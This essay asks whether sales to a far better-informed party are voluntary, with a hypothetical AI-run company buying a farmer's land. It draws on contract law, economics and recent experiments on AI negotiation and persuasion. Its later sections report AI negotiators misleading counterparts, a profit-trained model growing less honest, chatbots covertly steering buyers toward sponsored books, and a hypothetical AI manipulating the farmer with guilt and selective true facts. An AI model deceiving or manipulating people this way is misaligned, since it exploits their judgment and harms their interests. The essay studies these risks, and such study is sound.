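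Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, define ownership of an asset as the right to control everything about it that a contract hasn't given away. If a publisher wants an extra print run that the contract doesn't mention, the owner of the press can refuse or charge for agreeing. In their model, two managers sign a contract, each makes an investment that the contract cannot specify, and they bargain again once they know what needs doing. They always reach an efficient deal when they bargain again, but the earlier investments are inefficient because each manager invests less when the other will control the asset later.

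If the farmer owned the canal, the farmer would keep the whole $100,000 and plant the orchard. Grossman and Hart add that the company would then have less reason to invest in whatever it needs the canal for, so the canal should belong to the side whose effort matters more. Shared ownership can be a compromise. The company could also end the holdup by buying the farm, but that probably wouldn't satisfy a farmer who wants to keep farming.

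Having a second supplier requires the least from the farmer. *Vertical Integration* (2010) lists it among the alternatives to a merger, along with long contracts and joint ventures. With a $30,000 well as a fallback, the farmer keeps at least $70,000 from the orchard and can afford to plant it, perhaps without ever having to drill the well.

### Rescue at sea

Admiralty courts, which handle disputes at sea, have long dealt with people who had nobody else to turn to. One of the closest real cases to Hayek's oasis is *Post et al. v. Jones et al*, from the US Supreme Court's December 1856 term. The whaling ship *Richmond* had sailed from Long Island in 1846. In August 1849, nearly full of whale oil, it ran onto rocks in fog near the Bering Strait. The crew got ashore, but the coast was barren, winter was two or three weeks away, and the nearest safe port was five thousand miles off in Hawaii.

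Three other whalers came by with room in their holds. The captain of one agreed to take some of the crew, and some oil if the *Richmond*'s captain put it up for auction. They held the auction the next day. One captain bid a dollar a barrel for as much oil as he needed, the other two bid 75 cents, and the wreck went for five dollars. Nobody paid on the spot or kept accounts. When the oil reached New York, the *Richmond*'s owners sued.

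The Court held that the sale was void because there had been no market and no competition, and "one party had absolute power, and the other no choice but submission". The buyers argued that the sale was better for everyone than losing the whole cargo. The Court replied that this argument would justify any sale to a rescuer, on any terms. It treated the buyers as rescuers and gave them half of the property they had saved, plus freight for carrying the owners' half from Hawaii to New York.

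This is a good answer to Munger's worry that forbidding a bad bargain leaves the weaker party with something worse. The Court compared the auction with the same rescue at a reasonable price, and it made that price generous so that the next captain would still stop. It also considered that the rescuers had given up the chance to catch their own whales in the last days of the season, and judged that half the cargo made up for it.

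In *The Port Caledonia*, an English case of 1903, a ship was dragging her anchors toward another vessel when her captain asked a tug for help. The tug's master demanded "£1,000 or no rope", and the captain agreed. The court found the bargain too unreasonable to enforce and awarded the tug £200. An American judge, Choate, similarly refused to enforce a £4,000 agreement to tow the steamer *Adirondack*, and allowed only what the work and the risk justified.

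A ship's need for help doesn't by itself invalidate a rescue contract. Lennox-King's *Laying the Mark to Port and Starboard* illustrates the English rule with *The Rialto* (1891), in which the judge observed that a ship in danger is generally on unequal terms with its rescuer. To set the agreement aside, a court must also find the price exorbitant. A rescuer may refuse to help save property without a reward.

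Most salvage now uses a standard contract, the Lloyd's Open Form, under which the parties agree on the rescue at once and leave the price to an arbitrator in London. Lennox-King explains that this saves time when a ship is sinking. It also prevents the rescuer, who could sail away, from setting the price. The method depends on an arbitrator who can judge what the service was worth, which is easier for a tow than for a service only a superintelligence could provide.

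On land, English courts give much less help. In the UK Supreme Court's *Pakistan International Airline Corporation v Times Travel (UK) Ltd* (2021), a travel agency earned almost all its income from selling one airline's tickets. The airline threatened not to renew its contract unless the agency gave up its claims for unpaid commission, and the agency signed. A&O Shearman's *Hard-nosed commercial negotiation that exploits monopoly advantage not duress* recounts that the Court held the agency to the deal, although it could not have survived without the airline. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Court of Appeal had said in the same dispute that judges have always left the control of monopoly abuse to statute.

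### When a monopolist must deal

The relevant statutes are mainly competition laws, and protecting competition only sometimes helps the weaker party. By default, these laws let even a monopolist choose its customers.

American courts have made a few exceptions. In *United States v. Terminal Railroad Association* (1912), a group of railroads controlled every practical way of getting trains across the Mississippi at St. Louis. The Supreme Court imposed one of the economists' remedies, shared ownership, by ordering the group to let other railroads join on reasonable terms. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), a company with three of Aspen's four ski mountains pulled out of a joint ticket it had sold for years with the owner of the fourth. It then refused to sell lift tickets to its rival, even at full retail price. The Court upheld the verdict against the company because it had apparently given up profitable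 sales to hurt a competitor.

*Trinko* (2004) kept those exceptions small. A customer of one of Verizon's rivals sued, claiming that Verizon was sabotaging the rival's access to its telephone network. The Supreme Court threw out the claim because Verizon had never chosen to sell this kind of access, regulators were already forcing it to share, and the Court worried that firms wouldn't build networks if they had to open them to rivals afterwards. That worry is the holdup problem with the roles reversed. A company that spends $60 million on a canal can also lose its investment if a court later sets the price of water too low.

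In Europe the leading case is *Bronner* (1998). A small Austrian newspaper wanted to use the only nationwide home-delivery network, which belonged to a much larger rival. The Court of Justice held that a refusal is unlawful only if it is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm asking for access, has no objective justification, and concerns something indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute. The newspaper could use the post or kiosks instead. The rival's network was not indispensable just because the newspaper would lose money running its own at its small circulation.

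The Court relaxed this in February 2025, in a case about Android Auto, Google's system for running phone apps on a car's screen. Google had refused to make it work with an Italian app for finding and booking electric-car chargers. The Court held that when a dominant firm has built a platform for other companies to use, refusing one of them access can be unlawful even if that company's app could survive without the platform. Google could still refuse if opening the platform was technically impossible or would endanger the platform's security, and it could ask for reasonable payment.

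None of this would help the farmer much. A canal company that has long sold water to the whole valley is more like Google than like the owner of the newspaper network, so European law might help a little. But most of these cases are about firms kept out of a market, and a farmer the company wants to push off the land is not its competitor.

### Who could withhold AI?

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its Claude models that Windsurf, a coding software company, had been buying. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, was reportedly about to acquire Windsurf. Windsurf complained that it got less than a week's notice. Its position resembled the farmer's after planting the orchard, since it had built a product around models that other companies owned. But it had substitutes. It offered its users Google's Gemini at a discount and looked for other suppliers of Claude.

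The best AI models still have close substitutes. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores collected by the firm Artificial Analysis. He calculated that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. People can download an open-weight model and run it themselves, so its maker can't take it back. If every closed developer refused to serve the farmer tomorrow, the farmer could still have a workable substitute, roughly September's AI instead of December's.

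Raschka's figure comes from benchmark scores, though, and excludes models that developers keep to themselves. A three-month-old model is good enough to plan a harvest, but it may be a poor substitute when the farmer needs it to negotiate against the newest one, because the result then depends on which model is better.

Hardware is harder to replace. A downloaded model is useless without chips to run it, and the most advanced chips depend on machines that only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, has sold commercially. The United States used this dependence in October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Despite the restrictions, Chinese developers have stayed close behind with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

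For Hayek's desert case to apply, the alternatives would first have to fall far behind or vanish. That could happen if developers stopped releasing weights, or if progress sped up so much that three months made an enormous difference. People would also have to need AI in the way the settlers needed water. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who could work without its AI system might be in that position, and so might a town whose power grid only an AI can run. Finally, one owner, or several acting together, would have to control the supply for longer than users could hold out. That could happen because new data centers take years to build. A company run by a superintelligence could also gain the same power without meeting these conditions, by buying the water supply itself.

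Competition among AI companies would not protect everyone either. Hale's hungry worker faces many owners of food, and they all refuse him because he has no money. He escapes hunger because they want his labor. If AI systems could do his work for less than it costs to feed him, he would gain nothing by threatening to withhold it, however many companies sold food. The farmer has more bargaining power because the company wants this particular land. If the farmer refuses to sell, the company loses its share of an $800,000 surplus, so the farmer has a reason to find out what the company knows about the land.

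## Third test: what does the stronger side know that the weaker does not?

Suppose one farm in ten in the valley has lithium under it. A mining company would pay $700,000 for a farm with a proven deposit, and every other farm is worth $200,000, so the average is $250,000. An offer of $300,000 then looks like $50,000 more than the average farm is worth. But if the company has surveyed the whole valley and makes the offer only where it found lithium, every farmer who accepts gives up $400,000.

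Economists call this adverse selection, the tendency of a better-informed party to accept only deals that are bad for the other side. The best-known example is from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars. Sellers know whether their car is a "lemon" and buyers don't, so buyers will pay only what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price. Once they leave, the average car on sale is worse, so buyers offer less and the owners of middling cars leave too. In the extreme case nobody trades, even though buyers would pay a fair price for a good car.

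### Acquiring a company

In *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations* (1984), Samuelson and Bazerman studied buyers who bargain with a seller who knows more. The economist Richard Thaler reprints their best-known problem in *The Winner's Curse* (1988). A buyer wants to take over a firm. The owner knows what the firm is worth under its current management, but the buyer knows only that every value from $0 to $100 a share is equally likely. The firm is always worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the owner. The buyer makes one offer, and the owner accepts if it is at least what the firm is worth to the owner.

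A buyer who bids $60 loses an average of $15 on each purchase. The owner accepts $60 only if the firm is worth $60 or less to the owner, and those firms are worth an average of $30 to their owners and $45 to the buyer. Most people expect the bid to make about $15, because they reason that the firm is worth $50 to the owner on average, and therefore $75 to the buyer.

The same thing happens at any other price. If an owner accepts a bid of B, the firm is worth on average B/2 to the owner and 3B/4 to the buyer, so the buyer loses B/4 on average. The buyer's best bid is therefore zero, even though a sale would always create value, $25 a share on average.

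Over 90 percent of Samuelson and Bazerman's subjects bid more than zero, whether or not they were playing for money, and most bid between $50 and $75. Practice barely helped in a later experiment that Thaler describes, in which 69 business students at Northwestern played 20 rounds for money and saw the result after each one. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less, and the average bid rose slightly over the last few rounds.

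Professional experience may not carry over either. In a related experiment with auctions, managers of construction firms did no better than students, although they regularly bid for contracts. The experimenters thought the managers had learned rules of thumb for their own trade without learning the theory behind them. The rules of thumb a farmer has learned from thirty years of shrewd bargaining with grain dealers could likewise fail when the buyer is an AI.

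### Willingness to deal as evidence

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proves that under certain conditions private information gives people no reason to trade. The traders must not be risk-seekers, must agree on how to interpret new evidence, and must already have made every trade that would benefit them all given what they knew before. It must also be common knowledge that everyone finds the new trade acceptable, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Under these conditions, even if some traders have learned something in private, no one expects to gain from the new trade. It would only be a bet, and the other side's willingness to take it is a reason to refuse. The economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Groucho's joke that he wouldn't join any club that would have him as a member.

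Milgrom and Stokey show the reasoning with a small example. Two people, here called Ann and Ben, consider a one-dollar bet. Each partly sees a signal from 1 to 5 that is related to who will win.

| Signal | Chance of this signal and Ann winning | Chance of this signal and Ben winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 15% |
| 3 | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 15% | 5% |
| 5 | 5% | 20% |

Ann can't tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4. Ben can't tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. Ann knows only that it is 3 or 4, and Ben knows only that it is 2 or 3. On that information, each has a two-thirds chance of winning, so both want to bet.

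Now suppose each considers what the other's acceptance would reveal. Ben would recognize a 1 and refuse, since he would probably lose. So if Ann saw "1 or 2" and Ben accepted, she would know that the signal was 2, which favors him, and she would refuse. Ann would also refuse on a 5. So if Ben saw "4 or 5" and Ann accepted, he would know that the signal was 4, which favors her, and he would refuse. Both would accept only on a 3, where the odds are even and neither expects to gain.

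The theorem protects only people who follow the reasoning to the end. If Ben does and Ann uses only her own information, they will bet whenever the signal is 2 or 3, and Ben will win two times out of three. A farmer who bets against a superintelligence on next year's wheat price is probably in Ann's position.

The weaker side should treat the stronger side's willingness to deal as evidence about the deal. Before accepting $300,000, the farmer should ask why a company that knows so much about the valley wants this farm at this price.

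Sometimes the stronger side wants to trade for a reason that has nothing to do with secret knowledge. If the company is building a road to a new data center and offers $300,000 to every farm on the route, its offer isn't evidence of lithium. The no-trade theorem doesn't apply, because the land is worth more to the company than to the farmer for a reason they both know. Most everyday trade is like this. Buyers don't suspect a baker of hiding something about a loaf of bread, because the baker obviously has more bread than one household can eat.

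The known reason has to be large enough, though. Both sides in the takeover problem know that the firm is worth 50 percent more to the buyer, and the buyer still loses on average at any price. A bid would break even only if the firm were worth twice as much to the buyer as to the owner. The company could also want the road and know about the lithium, but mention only the road. The farmer can at least find out whether the neighbors on the route got the same offer.

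Suspicion can hurt the better-informed side too. When the buyer sensibly bids nothing, the owner of a good firm can't sell, so that owner has a reason to let an auditor check the books. An AI would have a similar reason to prove what it knew if people rightly distrusted it, but not if they kept accepting its offers.

### Does silence spoil consent?

The classic American case is the Supreme Court's *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817). One evening in February 1815, Hector Organ was in New Orleans bargaining with Francis Girault, of the trading firm Peter Laidlaw & Co., to buy 111 hogsheads of tobacco. That night three men brought word from the British fleet that negotiators had signed a treaty to end the War of 1812. Early the next morning, Organ heard the news from the brother of one of the men. The brother had a one-third interest in the profits from the tobacco. Organ called on Girault soon after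 sunrise.

Girault had not heard about the peace and asked whether there was any news that might raise the price. According to Laidlaw's lawyer, Organ said nothing. They closed the deal for about $7,500, and the news then raised the value of the tobacco by 30 to 50 percent. The firm took the tobacco back, and Organ sued.

Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. He thought it would be hard to set limits on such a duty when both sides had equal access to the information. But he added that neither side may "say or do anything tending to impose upon the other", and he sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Organ had done so. That left open whether silence in answer to a direct question can count as deception.

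Marshall's ruling concerned "extrinsic circumstances", such as a war ending, while lithium is part of the land itself. The published report of the case includes a long footnote on the French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier, who thought that a buyer wrongs the seller by hiding what he knows about the thing he is buying, but that courts should let the sale stand, partly because sellers ought to know their own goods best. The farmer probably does know the soil and drainage best, but an AI that has studied every geological record in the country may know far more about what lies three hundred meters down.

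*Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* (Kronman, 1978) distinguishes knowledge that people gain by deliberate search from knowledge they come across by luck. If buyers had to reveal whatever they found, they couldn't recover the cost of searching and would search less. Someone who overhears a useful fact has no such cost to recover. On this view, the company could stay silent about a lithium deposit in the valley if it had spent $5 million surveying for it, but not if its repair crew had struck the deposit while fixing the canal.

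*Mistake in Contract* also distinguishes information that creates wealth from information that only moves it between people. Finding lithium creates wealth, because somebody can then mine it. Organ's news mostly moved money from Laidlaw's side to his own, since one of the three men published it in a handbill at eight that morning. Organ also seems to have got the news through a well-placed friend rather than by searching, so neither distinction gives him much of a claim to stay silent.

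Kronman's argument weakens as the cost of searching falls. Suppose the company's AI infers the deposit from public satellite images, using five dollars' worth of computing. The company would need only a tiny reward to make that search worthwhile, not most of the value of a lithium mine. Even if the AI cost billions to build, a duty to tell this farmer about the lithium would hardly have discouraged a company that was building it for other purposes.

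The satellite images also show how vague Marshall's test is. Anybody can download them, so in one sense the farmer had equal access, but in practice the farmer had no chance of finding lithium in them. A theory by the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele, summarized in *Uncovering the Secrets of the Common Law*, fits this case better. She argues that courts require people to disclose deep secrets, which the other side doesn't even suspect, but usually not shallow ones. The exception is when the two sides start from such different positions that they don't have equal chances of discovering a shallow secret. *Choosing Between an Honest Bargain and No Bargain*, a paper on mineral leases, also warns that an exploration company may have a duty to tell an uninformed landowner what it has found, even if it has said nothing about the land's mineral value.

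A company that wants the land for its road can reasonably keep quiet about being willing to pay $1,000,000, since people rarely tell each other their reservation prices. Keeping quiet about the lithium is different, because the lithium raises the farmer's own outside option from $200,000 of farmland to a $700,000 sale to a mining firm. Colburn argues that people need good information about their options to choose voluntarily, and the farmer agreed to sell while badly mistaken about what refusing was worth. That weakens the farmer's consent even where the law allows the company to keep quiet.

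### Do AI negotiators exploit what they know?

So far, they often don't manage to. In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had AI models haggle over cheap groceries such as rice and canned tuna. They tested five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, each bargaining against a copy of itself, with 80 trials for each of four information conditions. In one condition, the seller knew both reservation prices, while the buyer knew only the range that the seller's price came from.

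The informed side misled the uninformed side. Another AI model graded the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies and 2 meant withholding information without lying, and the average scores were between about 1.0 and 1.3. Yet uninformed buyers took 58 to 70 percent of the surplus and uninformed sellers took 62 to 68 percent, although game theory predicts that the informed side will take most of it. The informed side tended to concede toward the ambitious price its uninformed opponent named.

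*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) found something similar in negotiations over ten terms of a car sale. When only the seller was told what the buyer cared about, the seller identified the buyer's priorities early and accurately, but used this mainly to accommodate the buyer. The buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off. People can have the same trouble. Samuelson and Bazerman found that informed sellers who could name a price didn't take full advantage of what they knew.

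The farmer would be unwise to rely on this. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model to maximize its own profit, it moved prices in its favor by roughly 35 to 47 percent of the surplus, and its honesty score fell even though nobody had rewarded it for deception. One trained seller pushed the average price above the most the buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money. A company that deploys an AI to buy land has an obvious reason to train it for profit.

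Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI models over supply contracts for *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026). The buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low, while the seller knew only that the two were equally likely. Buyers with high demand could get better terms by pretending it was low, and they sometimes tried to. But when each model bargained with itself, the buyer's average share ranged from 40 percent for OpenAI's models to 70 percent for Alibaba's, so the same private information was worth much more to some models than to others.

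Capability mattered most for avoiding bad deals. In the main experiment, the weakest tier of models agreed to contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 percent for the middle tier and none for the strongest. Buyers made this mistake more often than sellers even though they knew more, probably because their calculation was harder. When two OpenAI models bargained with each other, the stronger GPT-5.2 also took a larger share of the surplus than the smaller GPT-5-mini. Anthropic's Project Deal, in which AI agents traded employees' belongings, had a similar result. But the pattern did not hold across companies, and Alibaba's flagship model kept only 27 percent of the surplus when it sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google.

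In the grocery experiments, the informed side had only a reservation price to exploit, and the uninformed side could avoid a loss by sticking to its own limit. Such a limit wouldn't protect a farmer who set it without knowing about the lithium. The company could also do more than keep quiet. It could, for example, tell the farmer only the true facts that make selling look wise.

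## Fourth test: was the weaker side persuaded or manipulated?

Suppose the company's AI talks to the farmer for an hour, makes no threats and says nothing false, and the farmer agrees to sell. Whether the farmer sold voluntarily may then depend on how the AI changed the farmer's mind. Persuasion gives people reasons and leaves them to judge, whereas manipulation bypasses or subverts their judgment.

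The exact line between persuasion and manipulation is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists ten tactics that people commonly call manipulation, including charm, nagging, guilt trips and making people doubt their own judgment, and no definition fits all ten well.

### Three accounts of manipulation

The simplest account is that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers hypnosis and subliminal messages but hardly anything else, because someone who gives in to a guilt trip has usually thought about it first. But if we count any influence that isn't rational, then photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packs would be manipulative, and so would wearing a suit to a job interview, which is too broad.

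Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. He holds that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make them fall short of it. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters. The AI could therefore manipulate the farmer with true statements, for example by repeatedly bringing up the one bad harvest in thirty years.

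On a third account, manipulation is hidden influence. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their vulnerabilities. An influence is hidden if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. *Online Manipulation* (2019), by the same philosophers, includes the case of advertising aimed at vulnerable teenagers.

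Noggle's account and the hidden-influence account give different answers in two versions of the land sale. In one, the AI tells the farmer every evening that keeping the farm is selfish when the money could help the grandchildren. The grandchildren are well off, and the farmer has no reason to feel guilty. The farmer knows exactly what the AI is doing, but feels guilty anyway and sells. Noggle would call this manipulation because the guilt is misplaced, but on the hidden-influence account it isn't, because nothing is hidden.

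In the other version, a swindler once cheated the farmer, who has been terrified of contracts ever since. The AI notices this and adopts a slow, soothing style until the farmer is no more worried than the contract warrants. The farmer never realizes that the style was deliberate. The influence is hidden and works on a weakness, so it seems to be manipulation under Susser and colleagues' definition. But it moved the farmer's emotions closer to Noggle's ideal, so it isn't manipulation on Noggle's account.

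Noggle's account seems better in both cases, but it is awkward to apply to AI. His 1996 version depends on whether the influencer regards the belief or emotion as faulty, and it is unclear whether an AI system regards anything as faulty. Michael Klenk's account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, avoids this problem. He thinks manipulators are careless, in that they use whatever method works without regard to whether it shows people real reasons. That would describe an AI whose developers rewarded it only for closing sales.

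On most accounts, manipulation can benefit its target. If the AI plays on the farmer's guilt and then pays $900,000, it has still manipulated the farmer. The high price makes the manipulation less harmful but doesn't show that the farmer freely chose to sell.

### True statements that serve only the speaker

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone can steer a perfectly rational listener without lying or hiding anything. In its example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He and the judge both start out thinking there is a 30 percent chance of guilt, and the judge will convict if that rises to at least 50 percent. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to run, but must report the full results honestly.

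His best choice is an investigation that reports every guilty defendant as guilty, along with three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so the investigation reports 60 as guilty, 30 of whom are innocent. A defendant reported as guilty therefore has a 50 percent chance of being guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict.

The judge therefore convicts 60 defendants, though she knows that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. She is right about 70 of the 100, since she convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent ones. Without the investigation she would have acquitted everyone and also been right about 70, so it gained the prosecutor 60 convictions without making her more accurate.

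The company could do the same to a farmer who will sell only if there is at least an even chance that the well is running dry. If the real chance is 30 percent, the company can pay for a test that flags every failing well and three in seven of the sound ones. The farmer will then sell 60 percent of the time.

This isn't clearly manipulation under any of the three accounts. The farmer reasons correctly from honest results, knows who designed the test, and makes decisions at least as accurate as they would have been without it. But a more accurate test would have helped the farmer far more, and the company chose this one because it was less helpful. The verdict changes if the farmer mistakes the test for an impartial one, because the farmer will then overestimate the chance that the well will fail, which is the kind of faulty belief Noggle has in mind.

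The company might reply that it has to choose some test, and that every description of a farm leaves something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers a similar defense with an example. A man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes.

### An experiment with sponsored books

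Companies can already use AI to steer what people buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running one of five models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

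Across five conditions, the researchers measured how often people chose a sponsored book and how well they could tell which books the system had promoted. A participant's detection score was the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored, and anyone who had noticed no bias scored zero.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
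| Chatbot lists sponsored books first but describes all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot persuades but hides that it is doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Random choice would have produced about 20 percent, so the chat format had little effect by itself. Most of the effect came from the instruction to persuade. The fall from 61.2 to 55.5 percent with labels was not statistically significant. Hiding the persuasion made it weaker, but the chatbot still steered far more people than the search page did, and very few of them could tell.

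The models rarely invented facts. They praised the sponsored books lavishly and described the others flatly or with caveats and warnings. Their treatment of the other books best predicted success. The models chose their own tactics, so this doesn't prove that the tactics caused readers' choices. But it may help explain why the labels did so little, since the labels identified the books the chatbot was promoting without revealing that it was talking down the rest.

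The experiment probably makes people look easier to steer than they would be when selling a farm. The books were free, so participants lost little by choosing badly, and the researchers had asked them not to look the books up elsewhere, whereas a farmer could ask a neighbor. But the sponsored books were chosen at random, and a real company could pick the product or the argument most likely to work on each person.

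### Does it matter if people stand by their choice?

Salvi and colleagues then offered everyone $1 in place of the book. Between 30 and 39 percent kept the book, with no significant differences between the conditions. Next, the researchers explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, so most of those who had kept a book still wanted it.

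Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots produced genuine conviction. But most people in every condition preferred a dollar to a book, so few of them can have felt strongly about their choice. The second offer was also only between the same book and a dollar, and didn't include the books the chatbot had talked down. Someone steered away from a better book could sensibly keep the worse one rather than take the dollar.

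The people who changed their minds don't prove manipulation either. The drop was as large among people who had seen the labels all along, and even those whose chatbot had described every book neutrally showed a drop of about three points. Some people may resent learning that a company tried to influence them, even if they like what they bought.

The farmer's later opinion of the sale is therefore weak evidence of either persuasion or manipulation, which is a problem for Munger's condition that neither side should regret the trade. A year after the sale, the farmer may be content with $300,000 because the AI's gloomy account of the farm's future is still the only one they have heard. And a farmer who sold for good reasons may regret it when land prices rise. Better evidence would be what the AI said about keeping the farm, and what similar farmers did when no AI was trying to persuade them.

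### AI against skilled human persuaders

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than one point to the persuasive effect. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27 percent more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

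The most persuasive models made the most checkable claims in a conversation, and they also tended to be less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The errors may be a byproduct of making so many claims, since telling another model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

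The researchers also trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind most. Each time, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one that scored highest. With this method, a small model that anyone can download became about as persuasive as a much larger commercial one. The method closely fits Klenk's description, because it picks replies for their effect, whether or not they contain good reasons.

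If persuasion depends on producing facts quickly, AI should be able to beat even very skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Their human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them former world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, spent about eight hours preparing, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They shifted people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more.

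Forty-three of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They could practice against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They still lost by about four points. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, about 55 words every minute and a half, the difference disappeared. At full speed, the AI wrote nearly 300 words at once and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed down.

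How many of those claims were false had almost no bearing on whether the people hearing them thought their partner had made things up. This should worry the farmer more than the size of the AI's lead does.

AI could also get people to donate more money. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, which had raised money for Save the Children for years, tried to get participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to the charity. They raised donations by about 7 pence per person, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised them by about 21 pence.

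Most of the effect on opinions faded. Among people the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. That is reassuring for elections months away, but less so for the farmer, who needs to stay convinced only until the contract is signed. Waiting a few days before signing might not be enough either, since in the 2025 study more than a third of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month.

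These experiments involved typed conversations between strangers, mostly about policies, and none tested experienced salespeople or negotiators. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) found that the AI's lead varied with the model and with whether the persuader was arguing for something true, and that the lead shrank as people had more conversations. A farmer who has dealt with the company's AI for years might have learned to discount what it writes.

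### How persuasive could AI become?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. AI is arguably already superhuman at persuasion in typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a score for each of 275 human persuaders, and the best person's score was four points below the AI average. But a lead of a few points is very different from being able to talk anyone into anything, which is what many people mean by superhuman persuasion.

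People who doubt that AI will get that far point to diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 study estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would make it only 1.6 points more persuasive, and a hundred times as much only 3.2. There may also be hard limits to how far people can be persuaded, and outside a paid experiment few will sit through a long argument with a chatbot. Human brains have also had far longer to evolve defenses against persuasion than to evolve skill at, say, mathematics.

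The estimate about computing power is weaker evidence than it looks, because developers have other ways to make a model persuasive. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, but with different later training, were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness, which is more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

A third view is that AI doesn't need to be much more persuasive than people to have enormous influence, because it can talk to millions of people at once and many of them will already rely on it. Suppose an AI has done the farmer's accounts and summarized the mail for five years, and has been right about the weather, the taxes and the tractor. If it then advises the farmer to sell, it doesn't need a brilliant argument. A very capable AI could also find many deals that would benefit people, and persuade them just by showing them the evidence.

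This third view seems the most important for judging trade. If a slight edge in persuasion gets five more farmers in every hundred to sell, a company that approaches a million farmers gains 50,000 more farms, though hardly any of the farmers would notice anything unusual about their own conversation. But if the AI is persuasive only because it offers good deals and proves they are good, no one has manipulated the farmers, and any objection has to be about how much power the company ends up with.

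### The European Union's ban

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban applies only if a system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The techniques must also aim to materially distort people's behavior, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

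Steering someone to the wrong e-book would not be significant harm. Steering someone into selling a farm could be, depending on the baseline. A sale at $300,000 leaves the farmer better off than going on farming would, but much worse off than selling to a mining company that knows about the lithium. Under the Act's preamble, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation, so the company behind the AI would probably describe it as a good salesperson.

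People also have to notice the manipulation before they'll complain to a regulator. When the chatbots in the book experiment hid what they were doing, only about 15 percent of people reported any bias.

Even a farmer who did complain would struggle to prove that the AI changed the decision. In the book experiment, about 61 in 100 people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot tried to persuade them, compared with about 27 when it only listed those books first. So the persuasion probably changed the choices of about 34 people in 100, but nobody can say which 34, because any one of the 61 might have chosen the same book anyway.

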